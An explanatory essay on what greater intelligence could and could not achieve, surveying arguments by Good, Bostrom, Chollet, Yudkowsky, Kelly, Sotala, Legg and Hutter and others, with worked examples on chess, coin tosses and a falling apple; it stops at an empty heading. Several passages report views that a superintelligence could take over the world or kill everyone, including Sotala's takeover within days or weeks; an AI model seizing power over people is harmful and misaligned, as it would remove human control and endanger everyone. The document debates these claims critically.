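# What greater intelligence can and cannot achieve: the limits of superintelligence arguments

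## What does it mean to say that more intelligence can solve a problem?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is much better than the best human minds at practically every kind of thinking. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from Good's passage and studies mathematically how such a process might run. Some writers expect a superintelligence to cure most diseases and make the world rich, while others expect it to overpower or kill the people who built it. Both groups infer a superintelligence's effects on the world from how intelligent it would be. In a smaller literature, researchers examine this inference and try to work out what would still limit a mind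 of any ability.

### Intelligence and power

Ord remarks that even researchers who think intelligence is real and important do not agree on what it is. Most AI benchmarks measure what share of a set of tasks a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a program that needs a million examples to learn a skill is less intelligent than one that needs ten. For arguments about what a mind could achieve, it is enough to define intelligence as the ability to predict, plan and solve problems across many domains, as distinct from knowledge, resources and authority. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on tools, resources and position as well as on intelligence.

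Someone can work out why a boiler has failed and still be unable to fix it. Suppose a gifted physicist is staying with a friend when the heating fails on a January night. She has never looked inside a boiler, but from the pressure gauge and the sound of the pump she works out in ten minutes that a valve has stuck. The house stays cold because she has no spare valve, the shops are shut, and the law allows only a licensed fitter to open a gas appliance. In the morning, a fitter of ordinary ability arrives with parts and a licence, and has the radiators warm within an hour.

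Twice the intelligence would have shortened the physicist's ten minutes but would not have fixed the valve. It might have led her to think of the neighbour with an electric heater and of the right way to ask for it at midnight. People use their intelligence to get tools and allies, and much of the dispute over superintelligence is about how much a mind that started with little else could achieve this way. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction between intelligence, as the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

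The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 1997 wording, quoted in the online forum LessWrong's entry on the term, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not meet this definition, because it lacks the required breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the philosopher Schneider's label "savant" AI for systems that are superhuman in a few areas and far below people in others.

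In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a stronger version of superintelligence than Bostrom's, a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, limited only by the laws of physics. They choose this version because any task that is impossible for it is also impossible for every lesser mind. But a task that is possible with unlimited computing power may still be far beyond any machine that engineers could build.

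Forecasts about AI usually assume a good deal besides intelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The rest of its definition goes beyond intelligence to the system's autonomy and resources. The system has internet access and every other interface open to a person working remotely, it can pursue a task on its own for weeks, it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment, and its owners have enough hardware to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

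### Headroom and ceilings

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the ceiling, which is the best performance any mind could reach with the information and resources available. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small for two different reasons.

There are two reasons extra intelligence may not improve performance on a task. The first is that the task is so easy that people can already do it perfectly. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old never loses, so a superintelligence playing against one could only draw. The second is that even the best possible performance is low. Anyone calling a fair coin before each toss will be right half the time over the long run, whether they are a professor of statistics or the most capable mind that physics allows.

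A weak position can also lower the best result that intelligence can achieve. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player with only a king against a king and queen will lose to any club player who knows the standard checkmate.

Other tasks fall between these extremes. A better mind does better at them, but a less capable mind can't easily tell how much better. The games of the strongest grandmasters of 1950 gave little indication of how much better a machine would one day play. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks still have ample room for improvement. They grant that it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence, and that machines already beat people at some things. Neither observation helps much in estimating the room for improvement in a particular task, such as forecasting a war or designing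 a drug.

### Laplace's intelligence

Many of the stronger claims about intelligence draw on an idea that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyze all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Heninger and Johnson see why the idea is tempting, because if the world is that regular, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit the regularity and excel at anything.

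But Laplace gave his intelligence the laws of nature, the complete state of the world, and the capacity to calculate. Only the capacity to calculate is intelligence in the sense defined above. The other two are knowledge, which a mind has to get from somewhere. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described. Ord finds that writers discussing an intelligence explosion sometimes tacitly assume it would continue to the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational, much like Laplace's intelligence. He thinks the process might well stall far below those limits.

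Thought and data can improve predictions of a biased coin, but only up to a limit. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a player must call each toss in advance. If she knows nothing about the coin, she guesses and is right half the time. A hundred practice tosses will give her the bias to within about five percentage points, and ten thousand to within about half a point. Reasoning also helps. A player who notices the bias and calls heads on six tosses out of ten will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A better reasoner calls heads every time and is right 60% of the time, which more data or thought cannot improve.

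More intelligence cannot remove errors that come from irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that no reasoning can predict from the information that could be obtained. People disagree about what information could be obtained. Someone who must call a coin toss in advance cannot predict the result, but the coin obeys ordinary mechanics, so someone who could film the launch precisely enough might compute how it will land. Disputes over whether a system is unpredictable are therefore often about which measurements are possible and how practical they are. Heninger and Johnson argue that some uncertainty would remain with any instrument, because every measuring device has finite precision and because thermal noise and quantum effects limit what can be measured at small scales. How much those limits affect events of ordinary size depends on the system.

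### Marginal returns

Saying that more intelligence "can solve" a problem conflates the claim that some mind could solve it with the claim that a somewhat better mind than ours would get noticeably closer. The second claim is about marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind achieves when its intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. Those returns depend on what else is available. For the physicist with the boiler, the marginal return that night was close to zero because she had no spare valve or licence. If she had had both, the same ten minutes of thought would have been enough for her to get the heating working.

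They also depend on the measure used, as chess ratings show. Ord explains that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. Leaving draws aside, a player who starts level with an opponent and makes three such gains goes from winning 50% of their games to about 91%, then 99%, then 99.9%. The three steps are equal in rating points, but the odds grow exponentially, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, while the share of games won rises by 41, 8 and then less than 1 percentage point. A critic could cite this player's share of games won as proof of diminishing returns, and an enthusiast could cite the same player's odds as proof of the opposite.

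The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that diminishing returns don't imply that AI will be weak, because small advantages in intelligence can have nonlinear returns. The clearest case is a repeated contest. A gambler who wins 52% of even-money bets has barely better prospects than one who wins 50% if each places a single bet. After a thousand bets, the first gambler has about an 89% chance of being ahead, and after ten thousand, being ahead is almost certain. So someone whose accuracy can't rise far above chance can still win a lot. This requires that the contest repeats many times, that the edge persists, and that the other side keeps playing.

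### The limits, and who thinks they bind

Five kinds of limit recur in this literature.

- Information: a mind cannot infer what none of its evidence bears on, and Ord observes that the data available for training AI lack a great deal that nobody has put into words.
- Computation: some problems have so many possible answers that no physical machine could go through them all.
- Time for experiments: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrast the few hours in which the program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself with the two decades and more that self-driving cars took, because safety restricted how fast developers could scale up each round of learning on real roads.
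- Physical inputs: plans need energy, materials and machines to carry them out, and thinking harder does not supply these directly.
- Other agents: people, firms and states have aims of their own, and they respond to what a clever actor does.

Almost everyone accepts that these limits exist, but the main positions differ over how near they are and what they constrain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that intelligence can go far beyond the human level and is decisive for power. They conclude that a superintelligence could and would kill everyone. Amodei expects very large gains from a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in fields including biology and economic development, though he recognises several bottlenecks, such as the response time of the physical world, that may slow it down. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor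 argue that power is what matters, and that humans owe theirs more to tools than to raw intelligence. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and they expect the effects of AI to arrive over decades. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and theorem-proving, but he expects additional reasoning to bring diminishing returns in complex systems such as markets, societies and ecosystems, where many interacting parts make behaviour hard to derive.

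### One premise behind the hope and the fear

Amodei defines powerful AI in a hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeats the definition word for word in a worried one, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the first essay, this AI helps people make enormous advances in medicine and prosperity. He later asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He judges that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

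The premise supports both hopeful and fearful arguments because prediction, planning and problem-solving serve almost any goal. Predicting how a cell will react to a new molecule, for example, can help a doctor or a poisoner. The hopeful version already affects choices about present risks. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) disputes the argument that society should accept worse climate change in the short term in order to build a superintelligence that would then solve it. The paper finds too little reason to believe that such a system is close enough to justify the risk.

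Doubts about what intelligence can achieve should apply to both hopeful and catastrophic forecasts, though not always equally. Someone who doubts that pure reasoning could produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because nobody has yet gathered the necessary data, has the same reason to doubt that it could produce a dependable new plague. Heylighen uses diminishing returns to argue against extinction scenarios, but they would also weaken the case for promised abundance. A cure has to be safe in millions of different bodies, and regulators, doctors and patients all have to accept it. An attacker may need only one opening, doesn't need anyone's consent and can ignore side effects, but faces opponents who watch and adapt, whereas a disease adapts only through evolution. A limit that delays the hoped-for outcome by twenty years could therefore delay the catastrophic one by much less or much more,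 depending on the limit.

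## Is there a ceiling on intelligence itself?

Chaos, missing data and slow experiments limit what a mind can do with its intelligence. François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, argues that intelligence itself also has a limit. In a 2026 article for Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes posts from March in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing changes very little. He grants that smart people aren't quite at the bound.

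A guessing game shows why such a ratio has a maximum. One player picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and the other asks yes-or-no questions. Asking "is it 1?", then "is it 2?", and so on takes about 500 questions on average, while halving the remaining range each time never takes more than ten. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 numbers, so no strategy can guarantee fewer than ten questions, and a superintelligence could play no better than a child who knows to halve the range.

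Smith had raised a similar possibility himself. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when talking about where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better at choosing lunch than a fairly smart ordinary person.

But a limit on a ratio, such as efficiency, doesn't limit total output. A power station that already turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity can't double its efficiency, yet its owners can build ten more stations.

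### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because minds differ along many dimensions. He also argues that design always involves trade-offs, so specialists will outperform a mind that does everything. He thinks each dimension must be finite, since no known physical quantity is infinite, and asks what evidence shows that humans aren't already at the maximum. Finally, he rejects "thinkism", his term for the belief that a mind far above ours would bring instant progress.

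Kelly is right about the squirrel, but two minds can sometimes be ranked without a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it is more capable however anyone weighs the tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this, since it requires superiority in practically every field.

The trade-offs are a better objection, though they apply mainly to designs with the same resources. A modern phone takes better pictures than a cheap 1995 camera and calculates faster than a 1995 pocket calculator because its makers had far better components. A mind with much more hardware could outdo people at many unrelated tasks for the same reason, and it could also call on specialist programs.

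### A formula for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the best-known attempt to put every possible mind on one scale. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1 so that environments are comparable. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward there.

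They then need a way to combine infinitely many environments into one score. A plain average is impossible, so they give simpler environments more weight. The complexity of an environment, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The whole measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a program can describe and that keeps reward within the cap. An agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in these environments. The weight halves for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that needs a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

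The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter take our preference for 10 as a sign of intelligence.

This measure supports Chollet on one point. Because the weights add up to no more than 1, as do the rewards in each environment, no agent can score above 1. If humans score more than a ten-thousandth, "ten thousand times human intelligence" has no meaning on this scale. But nobody knows what humans score. No program can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say this makes it hard to build a practical test.

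Contrary to Kelly, the formula gives a single number for a squirrel, a person or a machine, but that number can hide large differences. Suppose there were only two environments, an easy game with a 2-bit program (weight 1/4) and a hard game with a 5-bit program (weight 1/32). An agent that earns 0.8 in the easy game and nothing in the hard one would score 0.2, the same as an agent that earns 0.7 in the easy game and 0.8 in the hard one. With equal weights, the second agent would score nearly twice as high as the first.

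Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends heavily on its weights, which favor simpler environments. Dominitz and Manski reject those weights in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they object that "simplicity" is itself vague. They use decision theory instead, in which a decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and asks how well each action would do in each state. Almost everyone agrees on discarding an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Usually no single remaining action is best, because the best choice differs from state to state.

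### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results from the 1990s, show that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This seems to rule out general intelligence.

For example, four coin tosses can produce 16 possible sequences. A rule for predicting the fourth toss from the first three might be "repeat the last result" or "always say tails". Any first three tosses can be followed by heads or tails, and the rule is right about one of them. Every such rule is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, however intelligent the predictor who chose it.

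In a 2017 essay, Chollet cited the theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The theorem treats all sequences as equally likely, but our universe is far more regular than that. A person who really believed all sequences were equally likely would learn nothing from experience, and would still put the chance of another head at 50% after a thousand heads in a row.

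A learner can exploit regularity without knowing its form beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. The rule learns the bias of any coin, and on a fair coin it soon settles near 50% and loses very little. It can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person spots quickly. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weights hypotheses by simplicity much as Legg and Hutter weight environments, would learn any pattern that a short program could generate, though no real computer could run it. Each of these learners works in a wider range of environments than the one before, and a mind more general than ours would be a further step in the same direction.

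The theorems do imply that no mind can learn without assumptions, and that "optimal" always means optimal for some set of problems. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell uses this to argue against Chollet's ball analogy. Evolution fitted human minds to the problems of our ancestors, such as keeping track of a small group of people, and we may be close to optimal at those and far from it elsewhere. But the theorems concern an average over all possible problems and don't determine how well we do on any particular one, so they don't support Towell's further claim that we are guaranteed to be weak at problems evolution never tested.

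### Room above the human brain

Biology gives some reason to think that intelligence could exceed the human level. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) lists several physical constraints on the brain. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, brain tissue needs a lot of energy, neurons send signals slowly, and wiring takes up a larger share of the brain's volume as it grows. These constraints may have stopped our brains from growing even though more intelligence would still have been useful. People also differ widely in how fast they learn, despite having brains of similar size and design.

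Yudkowsky also points out that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet no chimpanzee has built a rocket. Anyone who argues that small differences between brains can't matter much would have to explain why this one did. He thinks our ancestors' steadily growing brains show that the returns to brain size were increasing. Sotala allows that the returns may have been diminishing all along but still outweighed the drawbacks of larger brains.

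A machine could outperform us without a better conversion ratio than ours by running faster, holding more in memory, and making copies of itself. Chollet agrees that machines will be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let anyone think about them all at once. He points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among their many parts. AlphaFold is a good example of a machine finding patterns that people couldn't hold in mind, but it is poor evidence about learning efficiency because it trained on a vast store of structures that laboratories had already worked out.

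Smith suggests that some regularities may be too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to a colleague, so even a large team would miss them. He calls them "cloud laws". His main example is human language, which linguists failed for decades to reduce to simple rules and which language models then learned to produce. Smith admits that no one knows how many other parts of nature are like this. The ability to copy machines is a surer advantage than the ability to grasp cloud laws, because it helps even if no machine ever thinks better than the best human.

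### Chess

Chess is one of the few activities where we can measure the gap between the best humans and something better. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached, while the strongest engines are rated above 3,600 on computer rating lists. Under the Elo formula, a 700-point gap makes the engine a favourite by more than 50 to 1, ignoring draws. This figure is rough because engines are rated mostly against other engines. Still, after centuries of study, the best human players were far below what was possible.

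A fairly small material advantage gives a human a chance again. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, played four games against the engine Komodo with a different handicap in each. He drew three, including games in which Komodo started a pawn short, and lost one. In 2020 David Smerdon, a grandmaster well below the world's elite, beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. Since then, versions of the engine Leela trained specially for handicap games have beaten grandmasters at fast time limits despite starting without a knight.

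Letting the same chess engine search more positions brings smaller and smaller gains. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tested Stockfish on 100 middlegame positions from games it had played against itself. The test repeatedly doubled the engine's search budget and compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. Agreement improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to find one of those moves after searching 2^23 positions as after searching 2^30, or 128 times as many. Beyond about 2^19 positions, another doubling changed its move only 5% of the time.

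There are reasons to doubt the researchers' inference that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at planning. By their own estimate, a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. They judged Stockfish by its own longer searches, so the test could not reveal moves that the engine misjudges however deeply it searches. AlphaZero, which evaluated positions with a neural network, beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so the levelling off was at least partly due to Stockfish's method.

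AlphaZero won 155 of those games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. Most experts think chess is a draw with perfect play, in which case even a perfect player could not beat a perfect opponent. The engines may now be fairly close to the ceiling, at least when they play each other.

### How experts become good

Chess players get clear, quick feedback, and Sotala's review of research on human expertise suggests that this matters a great deal. He describes expertise as pattern recognition combined with mental simulation. An experienced firefighter who sees a burning garage recognises the type of fire and knows at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, she mentally simulates, for example, how a rescue harness would pull on a trapped person's body. Both abilities come from practice with feedback. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, become good at their jobs, while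 clinical psychologists and parole officers often do not.

Some fields have too little regularity for practice to help. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein say that a field has high "validity" if it offers stable relationships between observable cues and later events. Firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity, while predicting the long-term value of individual shares has close to zero. Sotala replies that validity also depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology, and a more capable mind might find usable cues in fields where we see none. This example only partly supports him, because better forecasts also required satellites, weather stations and faster computers.

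Sotala sees more obvious room for improvement in simulation. According to Klein's research, people's mental simulations contain about three causal factors and six steps. One professor considered only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, yet predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to capitalism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly because the government hesitated to close unproductive plants. A machine could include many more factors, and could add the government's caution to its model after the first mistake. But Sotala warns that more computer memory would not automatically produce a larger working memory, which may depend on how well a mind picks out what is relevant.

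He concludes that the limits of prediction don't set a meaningful upper bound on AI, and that an AI takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. His review supports the first claim better than the second. It gives good reasons to doubt that humans are at the ceiling, but he defends the timescale mainly by finding no proof that a takeover must take longer.

### Truths closed to some minds

Some philosophers discuss a different limit, on what a mind can understand at all. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argued that a type of mind can be "cognitively closed" to some truths because it can't form the necessary concepts. A monkey will never grasp what an electron is, however long it looks at the evidence. McGinn thinks humans are similarly unable to understand how the brain produces consciousness, and that a differently built mind might find the explanation easy.

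The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. He reasons from computers, where a machine that can already run any program can be improved only in speed and memory. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence would think faster than us and remember more, but we could in principle follow any explanation it had.

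In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone in 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not recognise them as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A patient teacher could have explained it to that person in an afternoon, as Deutsch would expect, but no teacher could explain it to a chimpanzee. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees never became universal explainers, and McGinn can ask how we know that there is no further threshold above us. It is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter, since nobody can produce an example of a truth that no human can understand.

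Kelly points out that the equivalence of all computers assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real mind has. A person may therefore be unable to do in practice what they could do in principle. For example, no one could finish a proof that takes ten thousand years to read, even if every line were easy.

### Do cleverer people achieve more?

Chollet argued in 2017 that if intelligence brought proportionate power, people with exceptional IQs would already be solving the great problems and running the world. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began tracking about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. As adults they did well in education and careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whose test scores as boys had been too low for the study, both did. Terman's critics cite this result, but Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 could easily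 have none.

A larger American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, found differences even within the most able 1%. Sotala reports that 20% of the lowest quarter of this group earned a doctorate, as did 32% of the highest quarter, compared with about 1% of the general population. Patents show the same pattern:

| Group | Share who earned a patent |
|---|---|
| General population | 1% |
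| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |

Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. These results show average ability at each level of pay, not how much extra pay ability brings. If luck and family background lift many moderately able men to the top, average ability there will level off even if greater ability raises everyone's pay.

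We can learn little about machines from these studies, because the people in them had brains of similar size, running at the same speed, and each had one body and one working life. Comparing how fast tall and short people run would not have helped anyone predict the speed of a car. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the mathematician John von Neumann, whose limited power over the world reveals little about a mind with a brain a hundred times larger that thinks a million times faster. But such a mind is hypothetical, and a lack of evidence against its power doesn't show that it would be powerful.

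### Intelligence stored in culture

Chollet also argued in 2017 that human intelligence lies mostly outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would have met few of the ideas that a schoolchild now takes for granted. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich supports this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with stories of lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior, weakened by a diet of nardoo, a fern they did not know how to prepare properly. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, ate the same fern safely using methods learned from earlier generations. They also kept alive the one member of the party who stayed with them.

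Yudkowsky answers with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and, in three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had learned about the game. No human could have done this alone. He also mentions Garry Kasparov's win in a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, which suggests human groups combine their intelligence badly.

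The Kasparov match was a single game. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, is stronger evidence. But Go is a closed problem, meaning that its rules are complete and a program can check its results without observing anything new. Burke and Wills would have needed new observations to work out the chemistry of nardoo.

Machines can acquire culture faster than people do. Every child starts from nothing, as Yudkowsky notes, whereas a program can read much of what humanity has written and pass what it learns to its copies. But a lot of culture has never been written down. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks spread among the employees. Smith expects companies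 to record such work with smart glasses and sensors so that AI can learn from it. Until they do, even a superintelligence that had read every book would have to rediscover those tricks by making mirrors.

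## How much can a mind infer from little data?

Zeiss's engineers learned to polish mirrors by making many of them. A better mind might learn the same skill from fewer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the boldest claims about how few observations it would need in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In the story, the average IQ is 140, and astronomers see stars brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After six weeks they have recorded 4,194,304 bits, and the flickering stops for ten years. Scientists work out that the bits are probably a picture of a world with five spatial dimensions. A second picture shows that objects in that world move, and a third shows how they accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

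The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow, not very bright senders stand for the humans who built it. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. He claims only that the theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", and the superintelligence might consider Newton's mechanics more likely.

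### Learning from three frames

Yudkowsky's superintelligence is Bayesian, meaning it gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by a fixed rule. To compare two hypotheses, it multiplies the odds between them by how many times more probable the new observation is under one than under the other. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre of the scene. An apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.5 millimetres by the second and 22 by the third. At a steady speed it would have fallen only 11 millimetres by the third frame, eleven pixels short of where it is, so that one frame all but rules out steady motion.

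Each frame also holds a lot of raw data. A modest webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. In *Einstein’s Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates that about 27 bits of evidence are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a hundred million, since each bit can halve the number of candidates. If every bit of data counted as evidence, three frames could single out any theory that physicists have ever written down. But a bit is evidence between two theories only if they make different predictions about it. Yudkowsky accepts this in the story, where he says that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version.

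The mind also needs a probability for each hypothesis before the first frame arrives. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the program that states it. If general relativity takes 500 bits more to state than the rule "everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate", it starts out 2^500 (about 10^150) times less probable and needs 500 bits of evidence in its favour to become equally probable. The apple's fall provides no such evidence if both theories predict the same pixels.

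Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can express, so it would include general relativity before the camera was on. Yudkowsky's claim is more interesting for a mind with finite time, which has to choose what to think about. He expects such a mind to reach the theory because the mathematics doesn't depend on seeing anything fall. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, about sixty years before Einstein used it in general relativity.

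### Many theories fit the same frames

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a detailed reply. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of the apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame plus a picture of some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky's actual claim was weaker, but most of the reply applies to it too.

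The frames show that the apple accelerates but not why. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, as titotal points out, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything above it. Objects might even speed up by nature unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10^25 times as massive as the apple. A second apple in the picture would count against his explanation, because a mind that knew nothing of the Earth would see two masses fall side by side without moving towards each other. Several theories can fit everything anyone has observed, a problem philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data.

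A webcam could not separate these theories, because the effects that distinguish them are too small. An apple takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, and during that time each effect moves it by roughly this much:

| Effect | Shift in position (metres) |
|---|---|
| One pixel, for comparison | 10^−3 |
| Gravity getting stronger closer to the Earth (Newton) | 5 × 10^−8 |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away (Newton) | 3 × 10^−12 |
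| Correction from general relativity | 10^−16 |

The relativistic correction is of the order of gh/c², where g is the acceleration of a falling body, h is the height of the fall and c is the speed of light. For a one-metre fall, this is 9.8 × 1 / (3 × 10^8)², or about one part in 10^16, a shift of less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

Averaging over many measurements helps, but precision improves only with the square root of their number. The correction is 10^13 times smaller than a pixel, so detecting it would take about 10^26 independent measurements. A camera that made a million of them in every frame would have to film falling apples for about 100 billion years. This assumes that the errors are purely random, but air movements cause errors that are not. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the pull of the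 second apple.

The simplest theory that fits the data can still be false. For a falling apple, that theory is constant downward acceleration, which is wrong because gravity weakens with height. Simplicity also depends partly on notation. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line, but it stands for ten linked equations about curved spacetime, and someone who had to define that geometry first would need a longer statement. If simplicity is measured by the length of a program, it depends on the programming language, and when there is little evidence, the choice of language can determine which theory ranks highest.

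A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that the mind has to explain the whole picture, including the light on the apple's skin and the existence of apples. Few simple sets of laws would produce a universe with fruit and cameras in it, and ours might be among the simplest that do. Yudkowsky describes such a search through all possible universes with simple physics, but he gives the searcher infinite computing power. The searcher would also have to specify where the camera is in such a universe, which could take far more bits than specifying the laws. It would also have to assume that the picture is real. At the end of his post, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and grass came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity.

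In 2022 a member of LessWrong set readers a small version of the story's puzzle, a file of unexplained binary data supposedly from aliens, and gave them two weeks to work out what had produced it. They needed two days. *Alien message contest solution* explains that a short program had generated the numbers by repeatedly taking two, x and y, from a queue and adding three new ones, xy + 1, x − y and y − x. The organiser saw the result as some evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded everything the program did. By contrast, a webcam records only a tiny part of a much larger system and misses most of what governs the apple's fall.

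### Generating, ranking and confirming

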